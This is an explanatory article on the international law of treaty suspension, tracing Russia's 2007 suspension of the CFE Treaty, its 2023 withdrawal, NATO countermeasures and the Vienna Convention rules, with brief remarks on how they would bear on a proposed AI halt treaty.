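# Russia's suspensions of the CFE Treaty and New START, and the same gap in an AI halt treaty

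## What it means in law to suspend a treaty

Russia has twice stopped carrying out an arms control treaty while maintaining that it was still a party. The first, in 2007, was the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), a 1990 agreement that reduced and balanced the forces of NATO and the Warsaw Pact. The second, in 2023, was New START, the 2010 agreement that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Russia called both steps suspensions, but neither treaty has a clause that allows one.

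Whether a state may lawfully suspend a treaty depends on the law of treaties, the rules on how agreements between states begin, change and end. Most of these rules are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969 and in force since 1980. The same rules would apply to an AI halt treaty, a proposed agreement under which states would stop or cap the training of the most capable AI systems.

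### Performing, breaching, suspending, withdrawing

A treaty might cap each side's missiles and require each to admit the other's inspectors ten times a year. A state performs the treaty by staying under the cap and admitting the inspectors. If it turns them away without a legal ground, it breaches the treaty. The breach doesn't change its obligations, so it must still admit the inspectors ten times the next year, and the other side has a claim over the inspections it was refused.

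Withdrawal ends the state's membership, normally after a notice period set in the treaty. The state must meet all its treaty obligations until that period ends. After that it takes on no new ones, although Article 70 of the Convention preserves rights and claims that arose earlier. Rejoining is a long process because the state must consent to the treaty again, as the treaty lawyer Duncan Hollis (2007) points out in *Russia Suspends CFE Treaty Participation*.

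A state that suspends a treaty remains a party to it. During the suspension, that state and the parties toward which it has suspended the treaty need not perform their treaty duties toward each other. When the suspension ends, those duties resume without a new signature or ratification.

An inspector who is refused entry cannot tell from the refusal alone whether the state has breached the treaty or suspended it. The difference is whether the state had a legally recognised ground for suspension. Under Article 42 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may end, leave or suspend a treaty only by applying the provisions of the treaty or of the Convention. When a state claims to have suspended a treaty and the other parties reply that it had no such ground, the usual term is a "purported suspension".

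### The grounds in the Vienna Convention

Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers ending a treaty or withdrawing from it, and Article 57 covers suspending it. Both allow this either under the treaty's own terms or with the consent of all the parties. Article 58 also allows some parties to a multilateral treaty to agree to suspend parts of it among themselves, if the treaty does not forbid this and the arrangement neither harms the other parties nor defeats the treaty's purpose.

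Arms control treaties seldom mention suspension, but they usually contain a supreme-interests clause. Under the CFE version, a party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must give at least 150 days' notice and describe the events. This raises the question of whether a right to withdraw includes a right to suspend.

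Hollis gives arguments for and against reading a right to withdraw as including a right to suspend. If treaty law aims to keep commitments stable, a pause does less harm than an exit, so a state that may withdraw should also be able to suspend. But the Convention covers withdrawal and suspension in separate articles, and nothing in them suggests that one right includes the other. He calls the matter uncertain. The case against looks stronger in light of Article 44, under which a state may use a treaty-based right to withdraw or suspend only for the whole treaty, unless the treaty provides or the parties agree otherwise. So even if a supreme-interests clause did include a power to suspend, it would not by itself let a state drop the inspections and keep the ceilings.

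Such a clause also leaves the judgement of "extraordinary events" largely to the state that invokes it. Other governments can object. When North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Russia and the two other depositaries, the governments that keep the treaty and circulate notices, jointly questioned whether its reasons met the test. North Korea halted its withdrawal that June, after the UN Security Council had asked it to reconsider. In Hollis's view, the question stays mainly political without an agreed outside body to review the reasons.

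**Material breach.** Article 60 lets a state respond to another party's serious violation. The Convention defines a material breach as a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not sanction, or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. In a two-party treaty the injured side may then end the treaty or suspend it, in whole or in part. With more parties the choice narrows:

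- All the other parties, acting unanimously, may suspend or end the treaty, either toward the violator alone or among everyone.
- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.
- Any party other than the violator may suspend the treaty for itself, if one state's material breach radically changes the position of every party.

The last rule suits arms control because when one state rearms, the value of every other state's restraint changes. The rule would probably cover an AI halt treaty for the same reason.

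Article 60 applies only when the treaty in question has been breached; bad relations or hostile acts in some other field are not enough. When news came in April 2007 that Russia might suspend the CFE Treaty over American missile defences, the opening post of Opinio Juris' *Russia “Suspends” Participation in Conventional Forces Treaty* could not identify a CFE provision that the defences would violate.

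**Fundamental change of circumstances.** Under Article 62, a state can argue that circumstances have changed fundamentally since the treaty was concluded, without accusing another party of a breach. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the extent of the duties still to be performed. If these conditions are met and the change does not result from the state's own breach, it may withdraw or, under the third paragraph, suspend the treaty instead. Russian officials cited this article for New START, with US support for Ukraine as the change, according to *Has New START Reached a Dead End?* (Parsie, 2024).

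A state with a ground for suspending a treaty must still notify the other parties in writing under Article 65, name the measure it proposes and give its reasons. It must then wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If no party objects, it may carry out the measure through a formal instrument. If any party objects, they must all seek a settlement by the peaceful means in the UN Charter, such as negotiation, mediation or arbitration. One sizeable loophole is that a state that stopped performing without notice may still put forward its ground later, in answer to a party that demands performance or alleges a violation.

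Article 72 frees the parties from performing the treaty toward each other during the suspension but otherwise leaves their legal relationship intact. Its second paragraph also requires them to refrain during that time from acts that tend to obstruct the treaty's resumption, a duty the rules on withdrawal do not contain.

It is unclear how much that duty forbids. The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that prepared the Convention, first proposed to prohibit acts that would make resumption impossible. The drafting committee at the Vienna conference changed the wording to avoid confusion with the separate doctrine of impossibility and, by Hollis's account of the records, took the duty to cover acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Hollis asks whether a state that has suspended a limit on forces may then build above the limit. Forbidding this would leave little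 point in suspending the treaty, but allowing it would mean that the state has to scrap what it has built when it returns, which could fairly be called an obstacle to resumption. Hollis wrote in 2007 that lawyers had hardly explored the question.

Article 72 governs only suspensions that accord with the treaty or the Convention. A state that suspends a treaty without legal grounds is still bound by all of its obligations, not only by the duty not to obstruct the treaty's resumption.

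### How high the Court set the bar

The fullest judicial treatment of these articles is the International Court of Justice's judgment in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997). In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a joint system of locks and power stations on the Danube. In 1989 Hungary suspended its share of the works and then abandoned part of them, because it feared harm to groundwater, wildlife and the wells that supplied most of Budapest's drinking water. Czechoslovakia went ahead with a substitute on its own territory, which both sides called Variant C. On 19 May 1992 Hungary gave notice that it was terminating the treaty, effective six days later. That October Czechoslovakia dammed the river on its territory and diverted 80 to 90 percent of the water into its own canal.

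Hungary argued before the International Court of Justice that it had suspended only the works, not the treaty. The Court rejected this distinction because stopping the works showed that Hungary was unwilling to comply with at least some of the treaty's provisions and made the joint system impossible to complete. A government that refuses a central duty therefore does not help its case by claiming that the treaty as a whole is unaffected.

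Hungary also pleaded necessity, the defence that a state had no other way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The Court ruled that necessity, even when proven, can excuse a state for not performing a treaty but does not end the treaty or the duty to comply. The treaty may lie dormant while the necessity lasts, but the duty revives as soon as the necessity passes. The Court added that a state is not the sole judge of whether it has met the conditions for necessity.

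The Court rejected Hungary's argument that circumstances had fundamentally changed. Hungary pointed to the fall of communism in both countries, the move from planned to market economies, the project's lower expected profits and advances in environmental science, but the Court found these insufficient, singly or together. It reasoned that political conditions in 1977 mattered to the treaty's conclusion but were not so closely tied to its aims of producing electricity, controlling floods and improving shipping that they formed an essential basis of consent. New environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen, and the treaty had articles that let the parties take account of it. The Court also read the negative wording of Article 62 as a sign that the plea applies only in exceptional cases.

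Hungary argued that Czechoslovakia had materially breached the treaty, but it invoked the breach too early. Czechoslovakia violated the treaty only when it diverted the river in October 1992. Building the works beforehand on its own soil was lawful, so in May Hungary had no breach to invoke. Hungary's case was also weakened by its six days' notice and by its earlier refusal to do its part, which had led to Czechoslovakia's violation. The Court held that even breaches by both sides did not end the treaty.

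The Court's reasoning applies only partly to arms control. Political conditions are background to a dam treaty, but an arms treaty rests on a military balance between particular states, so one of them could argue more strongly that this balance was the basis of its consent. It would still have to show that the change transformed its remaining duties. A war or a larger opposing alliance may make a missile ceiling less welcome, but the state's duty under the ceiling stays the same. Many arms control treaties also set up a commission where the parties can raise new problems, and on the Court's reasoning about adaptation clauses, such a body makes it harder to plead a fundamental change of circumstances.

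### Countermeasures

Besides invoking Article 60, a state injured by a breach may take a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful and reversible step meant to bring the violator back into compliance. Countermeasures belong to the law of state responsibility, which deals with the consequences of illegal acts. In Gabčíkovo, the International Court of Justice said that the law of treaties determines whether a state has validly suspended a treaty, while the law of state responsibility determines what follows if it has not.

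The International Law Commission adopted the *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* on 3 August 2001. They are not a treaty, but governments and courts use them as a guide to customary international law. Article 49 permits countermeasures only to induce the wrongdoing state to comply with its obligations. A countermeasure must consist of temporarily not performing an obligation, and the state taking it must, as far as possible, choose one that allows it to resume performance later. Article 51 requires countermeasures to be commensurate with the injury. The United Nations commentary on the articles stresses that a countermeasure is distinct from a suspension for material breach. The table compares the two.

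| | Suspension under Article 60 | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A material breach of the same treaty | A wrongful act against the state, including breach of a different treaty |
| What happens to the duty | It does not apply while the suspension lasts | It still applies, but the law excuses non-performance |
| Limits | Whole treaty or part of it; extra conditions if there are several parties | Proportionate to the injury, aimed at compliance, reversible as far as possible |
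| First step | Written notice with reasons, normally three months ahead | A demand that the wrongdoer stop or make amends |

Proportionality is the condition that has decided cases. Slovakia, which had taken over Czechoslovakia's side of the dispute, argued as a fallback that Variant C was a lawful countermeasure. The Court agreed that Variant C responded to a wrongful act and that Czechoslovakia had repeatedly asked Hungary to resume work, but it rejected the defence because taking most of the water from a shared river was out of proportion to the injury.

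An arbitral tribunal had been more generous in 1978, in the *Air Services Arbitration France v. US*. France had stopped the American airline Pan Am from switching to a different size of aircraft at a stop in a third country, and the United States answered with measures against French airlines. The tribunal weighed the principle at stake for American aviation policy as well as the money lost on each side, given the many similar agreements the United States had with other countries, and found the measures not clearly disproportionate. If principle counts, a state denied its inspections under an arms treaty has a good case for withholding its own data in return.

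When the United States began withholding New START data and notifications in March 2023, it called this a lawful countermeasure. That description fits a government that wants the treaty to survive, because a countermeasure presupposes that the treaty's duties still exist. The United States could therefore keep insisting that Russia was breaching them.

### Whom the Convention binds

Not every state in these disputes is a party to the Convention, which has 119 parties by the count in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). The Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Vienna Convention on the law of treaties*, lists Russia as a party through the Soviet accession of April 1986. Ukraine acceded the next month, and China, an obvious candidate for any AI halt treaty, acceded in 1997. The United States signed in 1970 and Iran in 1969, but neither has ratified.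 Most NATO members are parties, but France, Norway, Romania and Türkiye are not listed, and Iceland joined only in September 2025.

For states outside the Vienna Convention, the same rules matter as custom, which is general practice that states accept as law. The International Court of Justice regards Articles 60 to 62 as in many respects a statement of custom. It was more careful about Articles 65 to 67, noting that the parties to the case agreed that these at least generally reflect custom. It did not treat three months' notice as a fixed rule, since the right period depends on the case. The American government took a similar view of the whole text before it entered into force. The U.S. Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the document that put the text before senators, describes the Convention as the "authoritative guide to current treaty law and practice".

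If both states are parties to the Vienna Convention and an objection to a suspension is still unresolved after twelve months, Article 66 lets either of them ask the UN Secretary-General to set up a conciliation commission. The parties have up to two months to name four conciliators, who have up to two more to choose a chairman, and the commission then has a year to report. The report can come more than two years after the objection, and it is only a recommendation.

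When the Soviet Union acceded, it declared that such a dispute could go to conciliation only with the consent of all sides each time. It also rejected the rule in Article 45 that a state loses the right to invoke an old ground against a treaty if it has acquiesced in the treaty's continued operation. Several governments objected to the Soviet stance on Article 66. Britain replied that conciliation was inseparable from the rules on ending and suspending treaties, and that it therefore did not regard those rules as part of its treaty relations with the Soviet Union. Japan took the same position. Iceland, according to Overheid.nl, declared on its accession in 2025 that it too regards Article 66 as inseparable from the rest. On the British view, then, any law of suspension between Britain and Russia must be customary law.

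### Who decides whether a suspension is valid

Whether a suspension is valid determines whether the refusals made under it are lawful. If a state has a good ground and has given proper notice, it may refuse inspections, and the parties toward which it has suspended may refuse its inspectors in turn. It must only avoid obstructing the treaty's resumption. If it lacks a good ground, each refusal is a violation for which it owes amends, and the other parties may respond under Article 60 or with countermeasures. Russia is in the second position under New START, according to Parsie, who calls the 2023 suspension legally invalid and concludes that it did not release Russia from the treaty.

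Usually no court decides whether a suspension is lawful. Hungary and Slovakia got a judgment because both signed a special agreement to put their dispute before the Court, and the ruling still came eight years after Hungary stopped work. Governments competing over nuclear or conventional forces have shown little willingness to do the same. Each acts on its own reading of the law, and the suspending state still calls itself a party in good standing while the others call it a violator.

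## Russia and the CFE Treaty, 2007 to 2023

### What the treaty limited and how the parties checked it

NATO and the Warsaw Pact talked for 16 years about cutting conventional forces in Europe and achieved little. In March 1989 they began new talks covering the area from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains, and on 19 November 1990 the 22 participating states signed the CFE Treaty in Paris. It set equal ceilings for the two alliances on five types of weapon. JURIST's *Russia withdraws from the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2023) lists the five types. Each alliance then divided its total among its members. After the Soviet Union broke up, eight successor states divided the Soviet share at Tashkent in 1992. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *A Treaty That Ended the Cold War in Europe Is Denounced* (March 2015) gives Russia's share, which covered only its European territory.

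| Weapon | Ceiling for each alliance | Russia's ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 6,400 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 11,480 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 6,415 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 3,450 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 890 |

The treaty also limited where the weapons could be. The limits were stricter closer to the line of confrontation in central Europe, to keep either side from massing tanks there. Norway and Türkiye saw that the Soviet Union could still concentrate forces at the northern and southern edges of the continent, so they insisted on separate "flank" ceilings. According to Janet Andres, who worked on the negotiation for the United States, the Soviet Union was the only state for which these ceilings restricted where it could place forces on its own soil. Russia inherited the restriction, and its military disliked the flank limits more than the overall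 ceilings.

Each party gave the others detailed data on its holdings every December, notified them of military activities and admitted their inspectors. Representatives met in Vienna in the Joint Consultative Group, the treaty's standing body, to settle problems. By Andres's count, the parties eliminated about 70,000 weapons and carried out more than 5,000 on-site inspections in the treaty's first 17 years.

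The data exchange was useful even before the treaty was signed. On the eve of the Paris ceremony, the Soviet Union listed tens of thousands fewer weapons than the West had estimated. The Soviet military had moved some 57,000 weapons east of the Urals, beyond the treaty's reach, and had reassigned others to naval and coastal units, whose weapons it didn't count. NATO states delayed ratification until June 1991, when Moscow agreed to destroy at least 14,500 of the weapons it had moved.

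### The adapted treaty that never took effect

The Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991, and its former members began to look toward NATO. In 1996 Russia proposed modernising the CFE Treaty, hoping for a ceiling on NATO as a whole and an end to the flank limits. Russia was also having trouble meeting those limits. The war in Chechnya had kept it above them at the November 1995 deadline. A 1996 agreement, the Flank Document, eased the limits, but a second Chechen war took Russia over the new ones too. Lachowski (2008), in the SIPRI yearbook chapter *Conventional arms control*, dates Russia's formal breach of the Flank Document from 31 May 1999.

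The parties signed the Adaptation Agreement in Istanbul on 19 November 1999. It replaced the two alliance totals with a ceiling on each country's own forces and another on all ground equipment in that country, including foreign troops' equipment. It increased the number of inspections and, unlike the original treaty, let new states join. Russia did not get the NATO-wide ceiling or the end to the flank limits that it had wanted.

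At the same summit Russia made political commitments, known as the Istanbul commitments, that were not part of the treaty's text. It promised to withdraw part of its equipment from Georgia, agree a timetable for closing its bases there, and pull its forces out of Moldova. President Clinton said he would not seek ratification until Russia complied with the new ceilings. In 2002 NATO accepted Russia's claim that it had done so, but then insisted that Russia leave Georgia and Moldova before ratification.

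NATO governments said they were withholding ratification because they didn't want Georgia and Moldova to feel abandoned, and because the adapted treaty itself rested on the principle that foreign troops need the host state's consent. Russia replied that NATO had invented a link between the treaty and unrelated political pledges. Formally, NATO states had the stronger argument, because no government is obliged to another to ratify a treaty. But Russia could point out that all the parties had promised at Istanbul to ratify without delay.

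Russia kept some of its promises. It removed its treaty-limited equipment from Moldova in 2001 and finished leaving the second of two bases in Georgia in November 2007, a month before its suspension began. But it still had about 1,200 troops and 21,000 tonnes of ammunition in Moldova, according to Arms Control Today's *Europe Eager to Preserve CFE Treaty*, and about 200 troops in Georgia whom it called peacekeepers.

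The Adaptation Agreement needed ratification by all 30 parties, but only Belarus, Kazakhstan and Russia completed the process. Ukraine ratified it but did not deposit its ratification documents. The 1990 treaty therefore stayed in force, still dividing Europe into two groups of states, one of which no longer existed. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia joined NATO in 2004 without any CFE limits, and they could not join the 1990 treaty because it had no clause for new members.

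### From a moratorium to a suspension

In March 2007 Russia's delegation in Vienna presented a list of complaints about the treaty. By then the United States had announced plans to base missile defences in Poland and the Czech Republic and to rotate troops through Bulgaria and Romania. On 26 April Putin told the Russian parliament that it would be expedient to declare a moratorium on the treaty until every NATO member ratified it. According to the American embassy cable in Scoop's *Putin's State of the Federation Address*, this drew the loudest applause of the speech. Putin must have meant ratification of the Adaptation Agreement, since all the NATO states in the original treaty had ratified that treaty long before.

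Russia called an extraordinary conference of the parties, which met in Vienna from 12 to 15 June 2007. Russia demanded that the adapted treaty take effect, at least provisionally, by 1 July 2008, that the Baltic states join, that NATO accept lower total equipment limits to compensate for its enlargement, and that the flank limits end. NATO offered to replace the Russian troops in Moldova's breakaway region with an international peacekeeping force that could include Russians, and to help pay for removing the ammunition stored there. Its members promised to ratify the adapted treaty quickly once Russia had met its Istanbul commitments. The conference ended without an agreed document.

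Putin signed the decree on 13 July. The Foreign Ministry's statement, which Russia's ambassador circulated to the Conference on Disarmament as Loshchinin (2007), in *Letter dated 18 July 2007 from the Permanent Representative*, said that notices would go out the next day and that the suspension would begin 150 days after the parties received them. Russia took that period from the treaty's supreme-interests clause, Article XIX, and gave its reasons as the clause requires of a party that withdraws. It listed six circumstances, which Opinio Juris' *Russian Treaty Lawyers Work Lots of Overtime* reproduces:

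1. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland, Romania and Slovakia had joined NATO but still counted in the eastern group.
2. With its new members, NATO exceeded the limits for one group.
3. American deployments in Bulgaria and Romania would make this worse.
4. Several parties had broken their Istanbul promise to ratify the Adaptation Agreement early.
5. The Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia had not adjusted their territorial ceilings as promised at Istanbul.
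6. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania remained outside the treaty, so that nothing limited the forces that anyone might place there.

All six reasons concern the treaty's own subject, as Article XIX requires. They do not include missile defence, which had been prominent in the dispute in April, and Russian officials had by then denied that the two issues were linked. By leaving it out, Russia avoided the objection that Opinio Juris had raised in April.

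The second complaint had some basis in the treaty's text, which defines the western group as the states that signed or joined the founding treaties of the Western alliance. Read literally, that definition included Poland as soon as it joined NATO. The five ceilings together allow each group 78,800 weapons. By Andres's figures, the 19 countries in NATO in 1999 were entitled to about 89,000 weapons under the old treaty but held only 64,091. NATO's entitlements therefore exceeded the group limit, but its holdings were well below it, at least before the 2004 enlargement.

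Russia's complaints about the Istanbul summit were weaker. It cited the other parties' political promises there as reasons to suspend the treaty, but denied that its own promises there could be a reason for them to withhold ratification.

### What stopped and what continued

The suspension took effect at midnight Moscow time at the start of 12 December 2007. Russia stopped receiving and sending inspectors, and it stopped supplying data three days before the next annual exchange was due. It also declared itself free of every numerical limit, including the flank limits. In a statement reproduced in the OSCE's *533rd Plenary Meeting of the Forum* (2007), its delegation said that Russia did not plan a massive build-up or a concentration of forces on its neighbours' borders "in the current situation", and that future numbers would depend partly on NATO's restraint. General Yuri Baluyevsky, chief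 of the general staff, had already left open the option of exceeding the old limits.

Russia claimed release from the whole treaty, as Article 44 of the Vienna Convention generally requires, and continued only its attendance at the Joint Consultative Group. It described the suspension as a way to save European arms control and set conditions for returning. NATO had to compensate for its enlargement, the parties had to agree on restraint in stationing troops abroad and abolish the flank limits on Russian territory, Slovenia and the Baltic states had to join, and the adapted treaty had to enter into force and then be modernised further. If these conditions were met, Russia's president could resume the treaty by his own decision.

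NATO (2007) called Russia's suspension disappointing and stressed that the allies had spent months discussing Russia's concerns, including at special meetings in Bad Saarow, Paris and Madrid. The American statement, *Statement Regarding Russian “Suspension” of the CFE Treaty* (McCormack, 2007), put the word "suspension" in quotation marks. NATO governments still planned to keep sending Russia their own data, partly to make it easy for Russia to resume and partly to show the other parties that one state's refusal did not excuse theirs. They did so until November 2011.

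### Whether a right to withdraw includes a right to suspend

In the first days after the decree, no party openly disputed Russia's right to suspend the treaty. Hollis, writing for Opinio Juris that weekend, suspected that Washington was reluctant to narrow other states' freedom to leave treaties after its own recent withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The depositary's record, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, shows that Britain and Romania formally objected on 11 December 2007, the day before the suspension took effect. The United States, Türkiye, Canada and the Czech Republic followed between December 2007 and May 2008. Britain reserved the right to treat a suspension as an unlawful material breach. The United States said that neither the treaty nor customary law justified the suspension and that Russia's obligations "continue in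 force". The other 23 parties lodged no objection.

Russia replied through the depositary on 30 July 2008, more than a year after the decree. It invoked Article 57 of the Vienna Convention and argued that the CFE Treaty permitted suspension, because a party could suspend it on the grounds and by the procedure that Article XIX sets out for withdrawal.

Russia argued that its right to withdraw from the CFE Treaty included a right to suspend it, relying on the Latin maxim *in plus stat minus*, "the greater includes the lesser". It called the maxim a general principle of law with support in custom. It said that the International Court of Justice had followed the same logic in cases about the Court's own jurisdiction, and that the International Law Commission's drafting papers linked the two rights. It also cited the preamble to the Vienna Convention, which leaves custom to govern questions that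 the Convention does not regulate.

The appeal to the preamble is the weakest step in Russia's argument. The Convention regulates suspension and Article 42 rules out other grounds, so custom has no gap to fill. The argument is stronger if Russia uses the maxim only as a guide to what the parties meant by Article XIX. States that agreed to let each other withdraw on five months' notice had little reason to forbid suspension on the same notice, since a government that wanted relief would otherwise have to withdraw.

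A year before Russia replied, Hollis weighed the arguments on both sides and noted that the Convention protects the free consent of the parties as well as the stability of treaties. The other CFE states had consented to a clause that let a party leave, but not to one that let it stay and stop performing its obligations.

Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov, deputy editor of the *Moscow Journal of International Law*, looks in the Convention's negotiating history, which Hollis had not examined in his first post, for proof that a party may be able to suspend a treaty that doesn't mention suspension. In his account, in *Suspension of the Operation of the CFE Treaty* (Tuzmukhamedov, 2008), such a party wants to show its discontent with how others carry out the treaty without destroying it, and to show that it follows the rules. Negotiating history has limited weight here because the Convention's own rules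 of interpretation treat it as a supplementary aid, and the text the negotiators adopted kept withdrawal and suspension separate.

Most early assessments outside Russia criticized the suspension. Lachowski wrote that it had no legal basis. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Kremlin Would Re-Write or Kill CFE Treaty*, a July 2007 commentary, argued that a unilateral moratorium would violate the treaty once Russia put it into practice.

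The treaty's later history gives mixed evidence on whether suspension does less damage than withdrawal. For the other parties, Russia's suspension was in some respects worse than a withdrawal. Russia kept a seat in the Joint Consultative Group and went on receiving NATO data for almost four years while sending none. In 2008 it defined suspension as a temporary end to performance, but its 2007 notice had set no end date. However, the remaining 29 parties continued to carry out the treaty among themselves, and most of them suspended it only after Russia formally withdrew in 2023. That is consistent with the view that suspension does less damage, although Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine had by then given them a second reason to suspend.

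### Article 37(4) of Russia's treaty law

Under Russian law, the president could suspend a treaty more quickly than he could end one. Article 37(4) of the 1995 Federal Law on International Treaties covers treaties that Russia accepted by passing a federal law. The president may suspend such a treaty in cases "requiring the taking of urgent measures", but he must inform both chambers of parliament at once and submit a draft law on the suspension to the State Duma, the lower house. If the Duma rejects the draft, the treaty immediately applies again. The article does not let him terminate the treaty; termination requires a law from parliament.

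The Kremlin named this article as the basis for the decree, and the official statements follow its wording. The Foreign Ministry's July statement refers to circumstances that require "immediate measures", and the December statement refers to urgent ones. The measure was less urgent than this wording suggests, since it took effect five months after the decree. Putin informed both chambers and sent a bill to the Duma on 23 July. The chairman of its foreign affairs committee said that the timing of the debate would depend on how the other parties reacted. In November the Duma voted unanimously for the suspension, which was enacted as Federal Law 276-FZ of 29 November 2007.

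Hollis suggested that Russia may have suspended the treaty instead of withdrawing because, under this law, Putin had no authority in July to do more. This explains the decree's form well, but not why Russia remained a party for 16 years, since a Duma that unanimously approved the suspension would probably have approved a withdrawal too. Russia also could not rely on the law internationally, because Article 27 of the Vienna Convention bars a state from invoking its internal law to justify a failure to perform a treaty.

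### Russian forces after 2007

The other parties lost their inspected count of Russia's forces in December 2007, so they could no longer use the treaty to check Russia's promise not to build up on a massive scale. The numerical ceilings had probably not constrained Russia much, since they were higher than its needs or its actual holdings, according to the 2015 Eurasia Daily Monitor article. The flank limits and inspections did constrain it, because the limits restricted where Russia could concentrate its forces and the inspections let others see them. Before the vote, Baluyevsky complained to the Duma that the treaty let the United States constantly monitor Russian troops and their readiness in European Russia.

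Russia invaded Georgia in August 2008, less than nine months after the inspections stopped. Eurasia Daily Monitor argues that inspections could have revealed the preparations, and that the Kremlin may have suspended the treaty mainly to escape them. The timing and Baluyevsky's remarks make this plausible, but neither shows that the war was already planned when Russia suspended the treaty. Inspectors also might not have seen the right places, since Russia had earlier refused inspections in rebellious areas, citing the inspectors' safety.

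The article makes the same suggestion about 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea and backed a war in eastern Ukraine, and says that preparations could have begun much earlier. The evidence for this is weaker, since the article names no particular deployment that an inspection would have caught.

The lack of an agreed count also affected the argument about Russia's forces near Ukraine. In *Russia's suspension of the CFE Treaty*, a 2015 essay sympathetic to Moscow's grievances, Merlen called the reported build-up on the Russian side of the border largely fictitious and complained that commentators ignored American deployments in the Baltic states. If Russia had been implementing the treaty and the Baltic states had belonged to the adapted version, both claims could have been checked through the data exchange and inspections, but readers in 2015 had to decide whose account to trust.

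### From an open-ended pause to a formal exit

Western proposals to bring Russia back all failed. In November 2014 Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said the treaty was dead and Russia would not return to it. On 10 March 2015 Anton Mazur, who headed Russia's arms control delegation in Vienna, announced that Russia would stop attending the Joint Consultative Group. He complained that Western delegates used the meetings for pointless appeals to Russia to resume compliance. Russia asked Belarus to represent it in the group.

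Officials and commentators no longer agreed on what to call Russia's position. Mazur said that the withdrawal announced in 2007 was now complete, although Russia had not announced a withdrawal that year. The Russian historian Nadtochei described the new announcement as a suspension of participation in the treaty, which Russia had already suspended seven years earlier. The depositary still listed Russia as a party. The day after the announcement, the director of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department said he did not expect a return under any circumstances, which is hard to reconcile with a temporary measure.

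Russia took another eight years to leave the treaty. On 10 May 2023 Putin signed a decree on ending its participation, and the Duma passed the necessary law within a week, as Rosa Hernández (2023) reports in *Russia Formally Withdraws From CFE Treaty*. An American official told her that the decision changed nothing on the ground. On 9 June Russia gave the depositary 150 days' notice under the same clause it had used in 2007.

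As in 2007, Russia cited NATO's enlargement, the stationing of older members' weapons in newer member states and the failure to ratify the Adaptation Agreement. It also cited transfers of conventional arms by some of the parties, Finland's entry into NATO, which it called the last straw, and Sweden's pending membership. Russia did not mention its invasion of Ukraine in the notice, although its Foreign Ministry later accused NATO of direct responsibility for the war.

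Russia's withdrawal from the CFE Treaty took effect on 7 November 2023, almost 16 years after the suspension. The Moscow Times' *Russia Formally Quits Post-Cold War Arms Treaty With Europe* (2023) quotes the Russian Foreign Ministry as saying that even keeping the treaty formally in place had become unacceptable for Russia's security. The United States, which had rejected the suspension as baseless, accepted that the withdrawal was consistent with Article XIX.

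## NATO states' own suspensions of the CFE Treaty, 2011 to 2024

The NATO states that had objected to Russia's suspension of the CFE Treaty later made suspensions of their own. In 2011 they stopped carrying out part of the treaty toward Russia alone, and from November 2023 they suspended all of it toward all parties. By December 2025, 26 of the 29 states that remained in the treaty after Russia left had given notice of suspension. Their notices, which the Netherlands publishes as depositary in the Dutch Treaty Database, differ widely in their grounds and effective dates.

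### Four years of one-sided performance

From December 2007 until November 2011 the NATO allies kept sending Russia their data and notifications and stayed under their ceilings. According to Graef's *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, Russia had offered to keep supplying overall totals of its weapons as a sign of "good will", but not the detail the treaty requires. In March 2008 the allies warned in NATO's *NAC Statement on CFE* that the situation "cannot be sustained indefinitely".

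The same statement described a package the United States had offered Russia the previous autumn. NATO members would move toward ratifying the adapted treaty while Russia took agreed steps to settle the disputes over its forces in Moldova and Georgia. Members outside the treaty would declare themselves ready to join the adapted version, and once that version was in force, the allies would consider changing the equipment ceilings.

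The August 2008 war between Russia and Georgia ended work on the package. The Obama administration reopened informal talks in 2010, this time including the six NATO members that were not parties to the treaty. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Suspends CFE Treaty Implementation* reports that the talks stalled by mid-2011 because Russia would not return to compliance with the 1990 treaty or accept that foreign troops need the host state's consent.

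### What the allies stopped in November 2011

On 22 November 2011 the United States told the Joint Consultative Group in Vienna that it would immediately stop performing three duties toward Russia: sending data in the annual exchange, due on 15 December, sending notifications, and accepting inspections. The Dutch Treaty Database lists 16 NATO states, including the United States, that made such statements that day. Jamestown Foundation's *US, NATO Acknowledge Russian Kill of CFE Treaty* dates further allied statements to 29 November. Moldova, which is outside NATO, took the same step in December.

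The United States and Britain promised to keep to the numerical limits and to carry out the whole treaty toward every party except Russia. The United States also offered to resume carrying out the treaty in full if Russia did. In NATO's *Final statement* (2011), the allies' foreign ministers called the decisions a "considered response" to Russia's suspension and said that they were reversible.

State Department spokeswoman Victoria Nuland called the steps "countermeasures", in remarks that the Atlantic Council's *End of CFE* reproduces. The label fits because the allies withheld performance only from Russia, which had stopped performing, they could easily resume, and Britain said it hoped to encourage Russia to return to its obligations. The steps also met the proportionality condition, on which Czechoslovakia's defence failed in the Danube case, because Russia had stopped more than the allies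 did. The allies could also have relied on Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, as parties specially affected by Russia's breach.

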